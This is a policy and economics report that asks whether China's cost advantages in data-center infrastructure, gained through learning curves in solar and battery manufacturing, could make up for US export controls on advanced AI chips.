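# Whether manufacturing learning curves could offset chip export controls in the AI race

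## The question and what the export controls restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, aiming to limit the computing power that Chinese firms can use to train and run AI models. The chips also need buildings, power supplies, cooling and a great deal of electricity, and China makes much of the equipment for these cheaply and in very large volumes. Its cost advantage comes partly from the learning curve (also called Wright's law), the tendency of a product's unit cost to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time its cumulative output doubles. Solar panels and batteries are the best-known cases, and China leads the world in making both.

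Some people conclude from these facts that a country that builds everything around the chip more cheaply than anyone else can partly make up for scarce chips, either by spending the savings on more chips or by running larger numbers of weaker ones on abundant power. Others conclude that chips take up so much of a data center's cost, and are so short in supply, that saving money on everything else hardly matters. Feith, in an analysis for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, argues that compute is China's main chokepoint. He cites 2026 production figures of about 6.89 million chips for the US designer Nvidia and 62,000 to 160,000 for China's Huawei, both counted in equivalents of a recent Nvidia chip, the B300. He also notes that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that a shortage of advanced chips holds them back most. Their statements are useful evidence about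 which input runs out first, since the same companies also pay for buildings and power, but they don't show how far cheap infrastructure softens the shortage.

### Chips, servers and compute

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the work of training an AI model and of running it afterwards (inference). High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, sits beside the processor and feeds it data. The processor is idle while it waits for data, so memory speed can matter as much as processor speed. Manufacturers mount several accelerators, often eight, in a server with ordinary processors and network links. A data center holds thousands of servers, along with electrical transformers, cooling equipment and the cables that let many servers work on one job.

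Compute is the amount of calculation that a stock of AI chips can do. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, 8-bit being a low numerical precision that suits AI work. On this scale, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips equal 126 H100s, while 50,000 chips, four-fifths of them newer B200s, equal about 111,000.

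The H100-equivalent measures peak speed and ignores memory, the links between chips, electricity use and software quality. The H200, an Nvidia chip that figures heavily in the politics of the controls, has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. It therefore counts as one H100-equivalent even though it handles many inference jobs better. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports a larger boost to inference from these sales when the calculation accounts for memory.

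Software, by contrast, is a disadvantage for Chinese hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, so a Huawei chip may reach a smaller share of its rated speed than an Nvidia chip does. Electricity use matters most for infrastructure. Two stocks of chips that are equal in H100-equivalents can need very different amounts of power, and a country with cheap and plentiful power can more easily run the stock that needs more.

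### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, issued the original rule on October 7, 2022. It covers advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making advanced semiconductors. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the rule a year later. Since November 17, 2023, sellers have also needed a license to supply these chips to a company headquartered in China, even when the buyer's office or data center is in another country. BIS restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking tools. The controls therefore limit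 China's access to finished chips and to the memory and equipment it could use to make its own.

U.S. policy on finished chips then tightened and later loosened. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required licenses for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, the rule caps a seller's shipments to China and Macau at half of what it ships of the same product to customers in the United States.

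The newest major rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and mainly targets remote access. A Chinese AI developer can use chips it does not own by renting time over the internet on servers in, say, Malaysia. According to BIS's summary in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media feeds.

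Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the rule, puts the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across a single data center or several linked ones. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. Leading AI data centers have tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so the exemption is large enough for ordinary business computing but not for training a frontier model. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

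The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS regards as likely transit points for chips diverted to China. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports. The rule also tightens the checks on foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-center chip unless they can show otherwise, and they have fewer ways to show this when the designer or its parent company is in a country subject to the license requirement. This makes it harder for Chinese firms to have their own AI chips made abroad.

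No later rule had replaced this one by December 4, 2026. On November 23, however, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed stricter chip bills that committee members want in the year-end defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators on that package are also considering the Chip Security Act. The version a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would require that, within a year of enactment, exported chips have a mechanism for verifying their location, such as location pings or on-site audits. None of these bills is law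 yet.

### How US chips still reach Chinese firms

Smuggling is the best-studied route. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure draws on two estimates. The supply-side estimate adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales up the sum for undetected cases. The demand-side estimate multiplies the number of gray-market vendors in China by their likely sales. The results were about 530,000 and 700,000, which is reassuring, although some of the same chips probably appear in both. The weak point is the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which is based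 partly on an analogy with tax evasion and strongly affects the total.

Trade records also suggest large flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, as Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China, based partly on a similar mismatch between Taiwanese and Chinese statistics. Part of that gap arises because China records where a good was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the good. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence, since servers that reach China from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary machines. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators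 on December 3 that he believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, as *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports.

Licensed sales have brought far fewer chips into China than the rules allow. IAPS calculated that H200 exports at the full cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level. In July a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). This was partly because Beijing also approves imports case by case. Chinese buyers such as ByteDance and Tencent had US permission to buy up to 100,000 chips each, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

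Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, after which Nvidia stopped shipping (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia gave no reason and has no current plans to resume. Epoch AI's smuggling cases imply a price of about $25,000 for an H100. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy just under 100,000 chips, about a seventh of the smuggling estimate.

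Rented capacity abroad may be the largest route and is the least well measured, because cloud companies do not publish how much compute their Chinese customers use. The online analysis *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only place the figure between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and mainly concludes that nobody knows. The November rule should shrink this route, and Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips. But BIS has few tools to control who remotely uses chips in data centers inside the United States because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

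In a scenario from the research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, firm enforcement against smuggling and remote access, combined with an end to H200 licenses, doubles the compute gap in 2027 from 6x to 12x. A smuggled chip runs in a Chinese building on Chinese electricity, but a chip that a Chinese firm rents in Johor or Texas doesn't benefit from China's low construction costs. If the November rule works, a larger share of the compute that Chinese firms use will be in China, where domestic costs apply, but the total will be smaller.

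### What the controls leave alone

The rules cover advanced chips, the computers that contain them, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chipmaking equipment, and the related software and technology. They do not restrict the other things China needs to build and power data centers, such as transformers, batteries, solar panels, cooling systems and construction, so China is free to expand its supply of these. Washington could gain little by restricting them too, because China makes these goods itself and sells them to the rest of the world.

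Whether that freedom is worth anything in the AI race depends on two tests.

The relative-cost test is whether manufacturing scale lowers China's costs more than America's. When a Chinese battery maker doubles its cumulative output and its costs fall, an American data center developer who buys the same batteries also pays less, apart from tariffs and shipping. Economists call this a learning spillover. Only the part of the saving that stays in China, because of trade barriers, local supply chains or skills that do not transfer abroad, counts as a Chinese advantage.

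The conversion test asks whether a lower cost turns into more compute. Suppose a firm has a budget B, pays p for each chip with its share of the server, and pays n per chip for everything else. Suppose also that it can obtain at most S chips, and that it has W units of power, of which each chip needs w. The number of chips it can run is then

N = min( S, B / (p + n), W / w ).

The smallest of the three terms is the binding constraint. If money runs out first, a fall in n lets the firm buy more chips. If chips run out first, a fall in n leaves N unchanged and the firm spends less. If power runs out first, more electricity would help, as would equipment to deliver it sooner.

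China could easily pass the relative-cost test and still fail the conversion test. The same formula may also give different answers in the two countries, because an American developer with plenty of chips may be waiting for a grid connection. S rises if Chinese factories learn to make more chips, or if firms accept weaker chips they would otherwise reject, though these need more power for the same work.

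## How learning curves work

Whether manufacturing scale lowers China's costs more than America's depends on how costs fall as total production grows, and on who benefits from that decline. In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, published a study of how the cost of an airplane changed as a factory built more of the same model. Each time the total number built doubled, the labor needed per plane fell by about 20%. At that rate, the eighth plane takes about 80% as much labor as the fourth, and the hundredth about 80% as much as the fiftieth.

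Wright worked with the average cost of all the planes built so far. Most later studies apply the same rule to the cost of the latest unit:

C = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−w)

Here C is the unit cost, Q is cumulative output (everything ever made), C₀ and Q₀ are the values at a chosen starting point, and the exponent w sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−w). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to w = 0.32. At that rate, a product that costs $100 at the start costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51.20 after three, a total fall of 49%.

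The formula ties cost to cumulative output rather than to time, so the yearly fall in cost depends on how fast that output grows. Each doubling takes as much output as everything made before it. If cumulative output grows by 30% a year, it doubles every 2.6 years, and a 20% learning rate cuts the cost by about 8% a year. If it grows by 3% a year, a doubling takes 23 years and the cost falls by about 1% a year. A product that the world has made in quantity for a century can therefore have a high learning rate and an almost constant cost.

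The same curve fits some products very different from propeller planes. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of space launches, reports that the cost per kilogram fell by 0.34% for every 1% rise in the cumulative payload launched, or 21% per doubling. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, many other products don't follow this pattern, including bicycles, fridges and coal power plants.

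### What the formula lumps together

Wright attributed falling costs to practice, because people get faster at a job they repeat. But many other changes also cut costs as cumulative output rises. Factories grow and spread their fixed costs over more units, and firms buy better machines, spend more on research and find cheaper materials. The formula counts all of these savings as gains from experience.

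The American Liberty Ships of the Second World War show how hard it is to separate the effect of practice from that of added machinery. In 1965 an economist attributed the steep fall in labor per ship to practice. In 2001 another economist, with better records of the shipyards' equipment, found that most of the gain came from added machinery.

Competition can also look like learning, because many datasets record prices rather than costs. Suppose a factory's cost stays at $75 per unit while new rivals force its price down from $100 to $80. If output doubled in the meantime, the price data show a learning rate of 20% even though the factory's cost has not fallen. The price could also go back up once the weaker rivals close.

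Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, separated several of these causes for electric-car batteries, whose cost fell by more than 90% in a decade. After controlling for industry-wide technical progress, factory scale, input costs and carmakers' experience assembling the vehicles, they estimated a learning rate of 9.2%, about half the 20% that analysts often assume for mass-produced goods.

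The reason costs fall matters when comparing countries. Practice benefits the firms that did the work, at least at first. Economies of scale benefit whoever runs the largest factories today, regardless of how much they made in the past. Cheaper materials help everyone who can buy them.

### How well the curve forecasts

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law against other laws on 62 technologies, from beer and aluminum to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. The test was hindcasting: fitting each law to the data up to some past year, forecasting costs in later years and measuring the error. Under one of the other laws, a generalized Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of output. Under another, Goddard's law, cost falls only through economies of scale, so it depends only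 on current annual output.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short horizons, but not dramatically so overall, which suggests that the efficiency of large factories accounts for a good part of what looks like learning. Forecast errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between laws.

Wright's and Moore's laws forecast costs almost equally well because cumulative output grew at a steady rate in almost every case Nagy and colleagues studied. If it grows by a steady percentage g each year while cost falls by a steady percentage m, plotting cost against cumulative output gives Wright's curve with w roughly equal to m/g, whatever caused the fall. Such data are good for forecasting but can't show whether increasing production sooner would lower costs sooner.

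Later work estimated the uncertainty in these forecasts. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) modeled cost as a random walk with a downward drift and found that forecast errors for 53 technologies follow a single distribution once properly scaled. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) applied the same approach to Wright's law, using data on 51 products. When output grows steadily, the expected squared error τ years ahead is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of past yearly changes used in the estimate. With five yearly changes, this expression is 1.2 at one year ahead and 30 at ten years, so the typical error is about five times as large at ten years as at one.

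The three studies use heavily overlapping datasets and share a co-author, J. Doyne Farmer of Oxford, so they are not three independent confirmations. Nagy and colleagues also chose technologies that had long records, which products that failed early seldom have.

### Does output lower cost, or does low cost raise output?

People buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so falling costs raise output as well as the other way round. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes a model by the economist William Nordhaus that shows how far this can distort estimates of learning. Suppose that experience has no effect on a product's cost, which falls by 5% a year because of scientific advances elsewhere. Suppose also that demand grows by 10% a year by itself, and by a further 1% for every 1% drop in price. Output then grows by about 15% a year while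 cost falls by 5%. A standard learning-curve calculation gives w = 5/15 = 0.33, a learning rate of 21%, even though experience did nothing to reduce the cost.

American arms production in the Second World War makes it easier to separate the effect of experience from other causes of falling costs, because orders depended on battlefield needs much more than on price. Output also rose and fell abruptly, so experience did not build up at a steady rate over time. Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labor needed per car kept falling.

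Lafond and his co-authors assembled three sets of wartime records and split the fall in cost into a part that followed experience and a part that followed a steady time trend. The trend accounted for 33% of the fall in labor per unit across 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles, 60% of the fall in unit cost across 523 military products, and 54% of the fall in an index of War Department contract prices. Experience accounted for the rest. The corresponding learning rates are about 14%, 4% and 7%, well below the 20% estimated from the labor data without the trend.

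These estimates depend on guesses about how much of each product factories had made before the war, and they leave out wartime research spending, for which monthly records don't exist. The contract-price result disappears when each category gets its own time trend. Still, under a wide range of assumptions about prewar output, the trend's share stays below about 70%. The evidence therefore supports an effect of output on cost, but one about half as large as a raw learning curve implies. The other half of the cost decline would probably have happened without the extra output, and much of it would reach producers in both countries.

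A second wartime study, Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2024), found that aircraft orders raised productivity mainly in plants that were already short of capacity, which responded by improving production methods, outsourcing more and acting to reduce absenteeism. By that logic, a factory with idle lines, which are common in industries that have overbuilt, learns less from an extra order. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* concluded from the records of a commercial aircraft maker that the experience gained from past production loses value over time, so a country that stops making something loses part of its lead.

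### Why some products learn faster than others

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, trace the differences between technologies to two properties, design complexity and the need for customization. In an interview for Roberts's *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt described complexity as how many other components must change when one does. A phone can take a bigger battery of the same voltage without trouble, while longer blades on a wind turbine may overload the rest of the machine. Solar modules need little customization and look the same in India and Switzerland, but a renovation has to be adapted to each building.

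A simple, standard product allows fast trial and error, because a factory can try an improvement today and see the result in thousands of units. The builders of a nuclear plant may wait years to apply a lesson to the next one, which may be in another country with another contractor. But a product also needs enough production steps to leave room for improvement. Schmidt pointed out that a stone axe has few, whereas a solar module goes through hundreds. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) compare technologies by size in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization*, and find that learning is faster for small units that factories replicate in large numbers than for large, indivisible ones.

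Most large projects combine both kinds of product. If half of a project's cost has a 20% learning rate and the other half doesn't fall at all, three doublings cut the total by 24%, compared with 49% if the whole cost had that learning rate. The half that falls then makes up only a third of the remaining cost, so each further doubling saves a smaller percentage.

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) splits the costs of solar and onshore wind in more than 60 countries into factory-made panels or turbines and everything else, chiefly other equipment, installation and permits. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the remaining costs of a wind farm have not fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. In solar, both parts of the cost fell by about 12% a year. The cost of site work can therefore fall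 quickly when the equipment crews install stays small and uniform.

### Learning kept at home and learning shared

Suppose two countries make the same product with the same starting costs and a learning rate of 20%, but one has made four times as much as the other. If each learns only from its own output, the leader is two doublings ahead and its costs are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its rival's, or 36% lower. If each learns equally from everything made anywhere, both have the same experience and the leader has no cost advantage. Between these extremes, each country learns from its own output and a share s of the other's, so the leader has (4 + s) / (1 + 4s) times its rival's experience. If s is 0.5, for example, the leader has 1.5 times as much experience and its costs are about 12% lower.

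| Share of the other country's output that counts (s) | Leader's cost advantage, 20% learning rate | Leader's cost advantage, 9.2% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 18% |
| 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 12% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Modest spillovers remove much of the lead, because the country that is behind gains more from the other's experience. At the lower learning rate, which Barwick and colleagues found for batteries, even a fourfold lead in experience with no spillover lowers costs by less than a fifth.

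How much manufacturing know-how crosses borders depends on the channel. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) lists joint ventures, licenses, foreign investment, engineers who change employers, and equipment makers that sell the same improved machines to all their customers. These channels carried solar manufacturing skills between Western and Chinese firms in the early 2000s.

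Governments and companies can also limit the spread of learning between countries. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, found strong cross-border spillovers in chipmaking but stressed that they result from deliberate choices by firms, which can cut a country off. In batteries, China instead used domestic-content rules for electric-car subsidies. According to *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a policy brief from Stanford's SCCEI, these rules steered orders to the local firms BYD and CATL, whose costs then fell faster than those of Panasonic and Samsung.

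Atouife and Jenkins consider it defensible to start by assuming that learning in site work stays mostly within one country, since the work depends on local labor, permits and contractors. Solar data cast some doubt on this. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that a country's gap from the world average in non-module costs shrinks by about 15% a year, or by half in a little over four years. They interpret this as learning spreading between countries, although non-module costs also include equipment that countries trade.

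Wind turbine prices suggest the opposite. Chinese and Western turbines cost about the same in the early 2000s, but Chinese ones now cost about a third as much. Baumgärtner and Farmer had only two short price series, so they could not establish whether China's own production experience explains the gap. Lower wages or thinner profit margins might contribute.

A lasting national lead therefore requires a product whose costs fall quickly with production experience, and the gains from that experience must stay in the country. Few products meet both conditions. Costs fall fastest for standard factory goods, but these are also the easiest to ship, so foreign buyers share in the savings.

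Trade barriers can keep foreign buyers from getting the lower costs that come with such a lead, but only up to a limit. If a Chinese manufacturer has a fourfold lead, the learning rate is 20% and there are no spillovers between producers, an American manufacturer's costs are 56% higher. Ignoring shipping, an American buyer facing a 25% tariff imports the product and pays 25% more than a buyer in China. Under a 100% tariff, the buyer chooses the American manufacturer and pays 56% more. The buyer's disadvantage is the smaller of the tariff and the domestic cost gap, and it shrinks further if a third country such as South Korea can supply the same product for less.

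## What solar panels and batteries show

The prices of solar modules and lithium-ion batteries have fallen further than those of almost any other energy equipment. China makes more of both than any other country, so these products are the best available test of whether a country that leads in volume keeps the savings or passes them on to customers abroad.

### How far prices have fallen

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that making a solar module, the finished panel, cost $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. The cost fell 96% in 32 years. The learning rate since the 1970s is usually estimated at about 20% per doubling of cumulative production.

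Complete solar plants have become cheaper too. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) puts the average cost of large plants that opened in 2024 at $691 per kilowatt, 87% below 2010, according to pv magazine. World solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts to about 1,880 over the same years, or five and a half doublings, which implies a learning rate of about 31%. That is faster than the rate for modules alone, which is odd because a plant also requires construction work. The choice of dates partly explains this, since the series starts soon after a silicon shortage had raised module prices and ends in a glut that lowered them.

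The pace is now slowing. The world added 510 gigawatts of solar in 2025, bringing the total to 2,391, according to PV Tech's *IRENA: World adds 510GW of new solar PV capacity in 2025*. At that rate, the next doubling will take nearly five years. With a learning rate of 20%, costs would fall by a little under 5% a year, compared with about 14% a year between 2010 and 2024. SolarQuarter (2026) reports that IRENA expects installation costs to fall by around 40% between 2026 and 2035, which is also about 5% a year. IRENA's outlook uses learning curves too, so it only weakly confirms this estimate.

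The standard series for battery prices is a yearly survey by the research firm BloombergNEF. It tracks the price per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage for a pack, meaning the battery cells plus their casing and electronics. McKerracher, who heads the firm's transport research, gives $1,474 for 2010 and $108 for 2025. The 2026 survey, which came out on December 1, shows a 5% rise from a restated $111 to $117, only the second increase since the series began in 2010. The firm's head of battery research, quoted in Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, regards the rise as a sign of a maturing industry and expects prices to fall more slowly from here.

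### One product, many learning rates

Published learning rates for lithium-ion cells run from 14% to 30%. To find out why they differ so much, Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, collected 25 price series and 27 series on market size and merged them into a few representative ones. Cell prices fell by about 97% after the first commercial sales in 1991. The learning rate for 1992 to 2016 depends on what the analyst counts:

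| Price of | Output counted as | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | Energy capacity | 18.9% |
| All cells | Number of cells | 20.4% |
| Cylindrical cells | Energy capacity | 20.1% |
| Cylindrical cells | Number of cylindrical cells | 24.0% |
| All cells, with credit for higher energy density | Number of cells | 27% |
| Cylindrical cells, with credit for higher energy density | Number of cylindrical cells | 31% |

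Learning rates are lower when output is measured in energy rather than in cells, because each cell now stores more energy. Annual output has grown about 13,000-fold in cells since 1992 but 50,000-fold in energy, so the same fall in price is spread over more doublings. The last two rows treat a denser battery as a better product, which is reasonable for a phone or a car but less so for a stationary battery beside a data center.

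The estimated learning rate also depends on the period chosen. Ziegler and Trancik calculated it for every span of seven years or more between 1991 and 2016, using a single pair of data series, and the results covered nearly the whole published range. Such differences greatly affect forecasts. Extrapolating the older price series gave dates between 2009 and 2027 for cells to reach $75 per kWh in 2018 dollars. Cells for electric cars averaged $78 per kWh in 2026, which is below that threshold after inflation, so the early dates were wrong by more than a decade.

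All of these figures are calculated as if output caused the whole price fall, unlike the 9.2% that Barwick and colleagues estimated. Buyers can use a rate near 20% to forecast battery prices, but 9.2% is the better guide to how far China's own production experience has put it ahead.

### What brought costs down

Kavlak and colleagues approached the causes from the engineering side. They wrote the cost of a module, per watt, as an equation:

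cost per watt = [ A·v·ρ·p + c·A + p₀·(K/K₀)^(−0.27) ] / (k·A·η·y)

The three terms in brackets are the costs per cell of silicon, other materials, and everything that depends on factory size, such as labor, electricity and machinery. A is the area of a silicon wafer, v the thickness of silicon used (including sawing losses), ρ the density of silicon, p its price, and c the cost of other materials per unit of area. K is the plant's yearly output and p₀ its cost level at a reference size K₀. With this exponent, a plant ten times larger has size-dependent costs about 46% lower per module. In the denominator, η is the module's efficiency, y the share of output that passes inspection, and k a constant for the strength of sunlight and the layout of the panel.

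Attributing the savings is harder, because these factors all changed at once and multiply one another. A more efficient module spreads every other cost over more watts. The method multiplies the logarithm of each factor's proportional change by the average total of the costs it affects over the period. Between 1980 and 2001, for example, efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, and the natural logarithm of 13/8 is 0.49. The average costs in that period were $3.48 per watt for silicon, $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for plant costs, or $12.33 in all. Multiplying the two gives a saving from efficiency of about $6 per watt, or 24% of the total fall of $25.

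From 1980 to 2012, higher efficiency accounted for 23% of the decline, cheaper non-silicon materials for 21%, lower silicon prices for 16%, and using less silicon for 14%. Larger wafers and larger plants accounted for 11% each. After 2001, the typical plant grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts of yearly output, and plant size became the largest cause of the decline, at 36%.

*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) applies the same method to the high-energy version of the cylindrical cell used in older laptops. The cell's cost fell from about $810 per kWh in the late 1990s to about $210 in the early 2010s. Packing more charge into the same volume accounted for 38% of the drop (34% to 43% depending on the input data), and cheaper cathode materials accounted for 18%. Lower plant-related costs accounted for 14%, though the data are limited and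 estimates range from 1% to 26%.

Both studies then sorted these changes by the kind of effort behind them:

| Share of the cost decline | Solar modules, 1980–2012 | Battery cells, late 1990s to early 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 59% | 54% |
| Economies of scale | 22% | 30% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 2% |
| Other | 12% | 14% |

So practice on the production line, which gave the learning curve its name, explains very little here. This is partly because an improvement counts as learning by doing only if it came out of routine production, while anything worked out on a pilot line counts as research. A broader definition would give learning by doing a larger share. The results also depend on choices in the cost equation. An earlier study of solar by Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the 1980–2001 cost decline to plant size, while Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8%, because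 he let all costs fall with plant size and they let only non-material costs do so. In solar, research ranked first and practice a distant third under every alternative way of classifying the improvements that Kavlak and colleagues tried. In batteries, that ranking held under nearly all the alternatives.

Large markets still matter. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that expanded demand caused about 60% of the decline in solar costs, because they paid for bigger factories and gave private firms a reason to do research. That estimate assumes that half of the research was private.

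Neither research nor plant size secures a lasting lead by itself. Research results tend to spread, and a rival with capital and enough customers can build big plants without decades of practice. However, the battery study offers little evidence about the years in which China pulled ahead, because it stops at 2015 and leaves out prices for lithium iron phosphate (LFP), the cheaper, nickel- and cobalt-free chemistry on which Chinese firms built their dominance.

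### How China came to lead

The solar and lithium-ion battery industries both began outside China. American and Japanese firms led solar manufacturing for decades, and Sony sold the first lithium-ion cells in 1991. Germany created the first mass market for solar with a 2000 law, strengthened in 2004, that guaranteed a high price for solar electricity for twenty years. Demand exceeded supply, and Chinese entrepreneurs bought complete production lines from German, Swiss and American equipment makers, who would sell to anyone. The entrepreneurs exported nearly everything they made. Suntech, the best known of their firms, opened its first line in 2002 under a founder who had trained in Australia.

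The machines were for sale everywhere, so access to them cannot explain why China won. Credit was part of the reason. After the 2008 financial crisis, while Western manufacturers struggled to borrow, the state-owned China Development Bank opened credit lines worth tens of billions of dollars to solar firms. In 2011, as Europe was cutting its support for solar, China also encouraged demand at home by introducing a guaranteed price for solar power. According to IRENA, close to two-thirds of the world's new solar capacity in 2025 was in China. Suppliers of glass, silver paste, frames and eventually production machines grew up around the module factories, so a plant manager in Jiangsu can get a new part or a changed recipe in days, while one in Ohio may have to wait for a shipment by sea.

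Batteries followed a similar path, but China protected its battery makers more, through domestic-content rules that favored BYD and CATL. The lithium iron phosphate (LFP) chemistry came out of a laboratory at the University of Texas. The foreign owners of the main patents let Chinese firms use it without fees as long as they sold the cells inside China, and the patents expired around 2022. A123 Systems, the American company that had done most to commercialize LFP, went bankrupt in 2012, and a Chinese car-parts group bought it. The United States had the invention and one of the early manufacturers, but few customers for the batteries.

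I doubt that any one of these causes would have been enough.

 Malaysia and India could buy the same machines, and Western governments also lent to solar and battery firms, without a comparable result.

### Learning, subsidy and selling below cost

The recent fall in solar prices overstates how much Chinese manufacturers have learned. Chinese module prices fell by roughly 60% during 2023 and 2024, while world solar capacity grew by about 80%. At a learning rate of 20%, that growth would lower costs by about 17%. Most of the remaining price decline came from a collapse in the price of refined silicon and from factories cutting prices to keep running. Longi, one of the largest manufacturers, lost about 8.6 billion yuan in 2024. North American Clean Energy's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025* cites IRENA as saying that margins are thin and prices are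 close to production cost. It also reports that quarterly investment in clean-technology factories fell from $70 billion in 2023 to $35 billion by the end of 2025, and that component prices are now rising.

Battery storage shows the same thing over a shorter time. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports that the installed cost of large four-hour storage systems fell by close to 30% in 2025, to about $140 per kWh. At a learning rate of 20%, cumulative output would have had to triple within the year to produce that fall. Battery demand is growing quickly, but much more slowly than that. Bird (2026) reports that demand in the first seven months of 2026 passed one terawatt-hour (a billion kWh), as much as in the whole of 2023. BloombergNEF attributed the cheaper packs of 2025 to overcapacity, fierce competition and the shift to lithium iron phosphate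 (LFP) batteries. A shift in chemistry lowers the average price even if no single type of battery gets cheaper.

Part of the fall then reversed, even though output was higher than ever. The price of packs for stationary storage rose 23% in 2026, to $89 per kWh, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026), because Chinese storage demand exceeded expectations while material costs rose.

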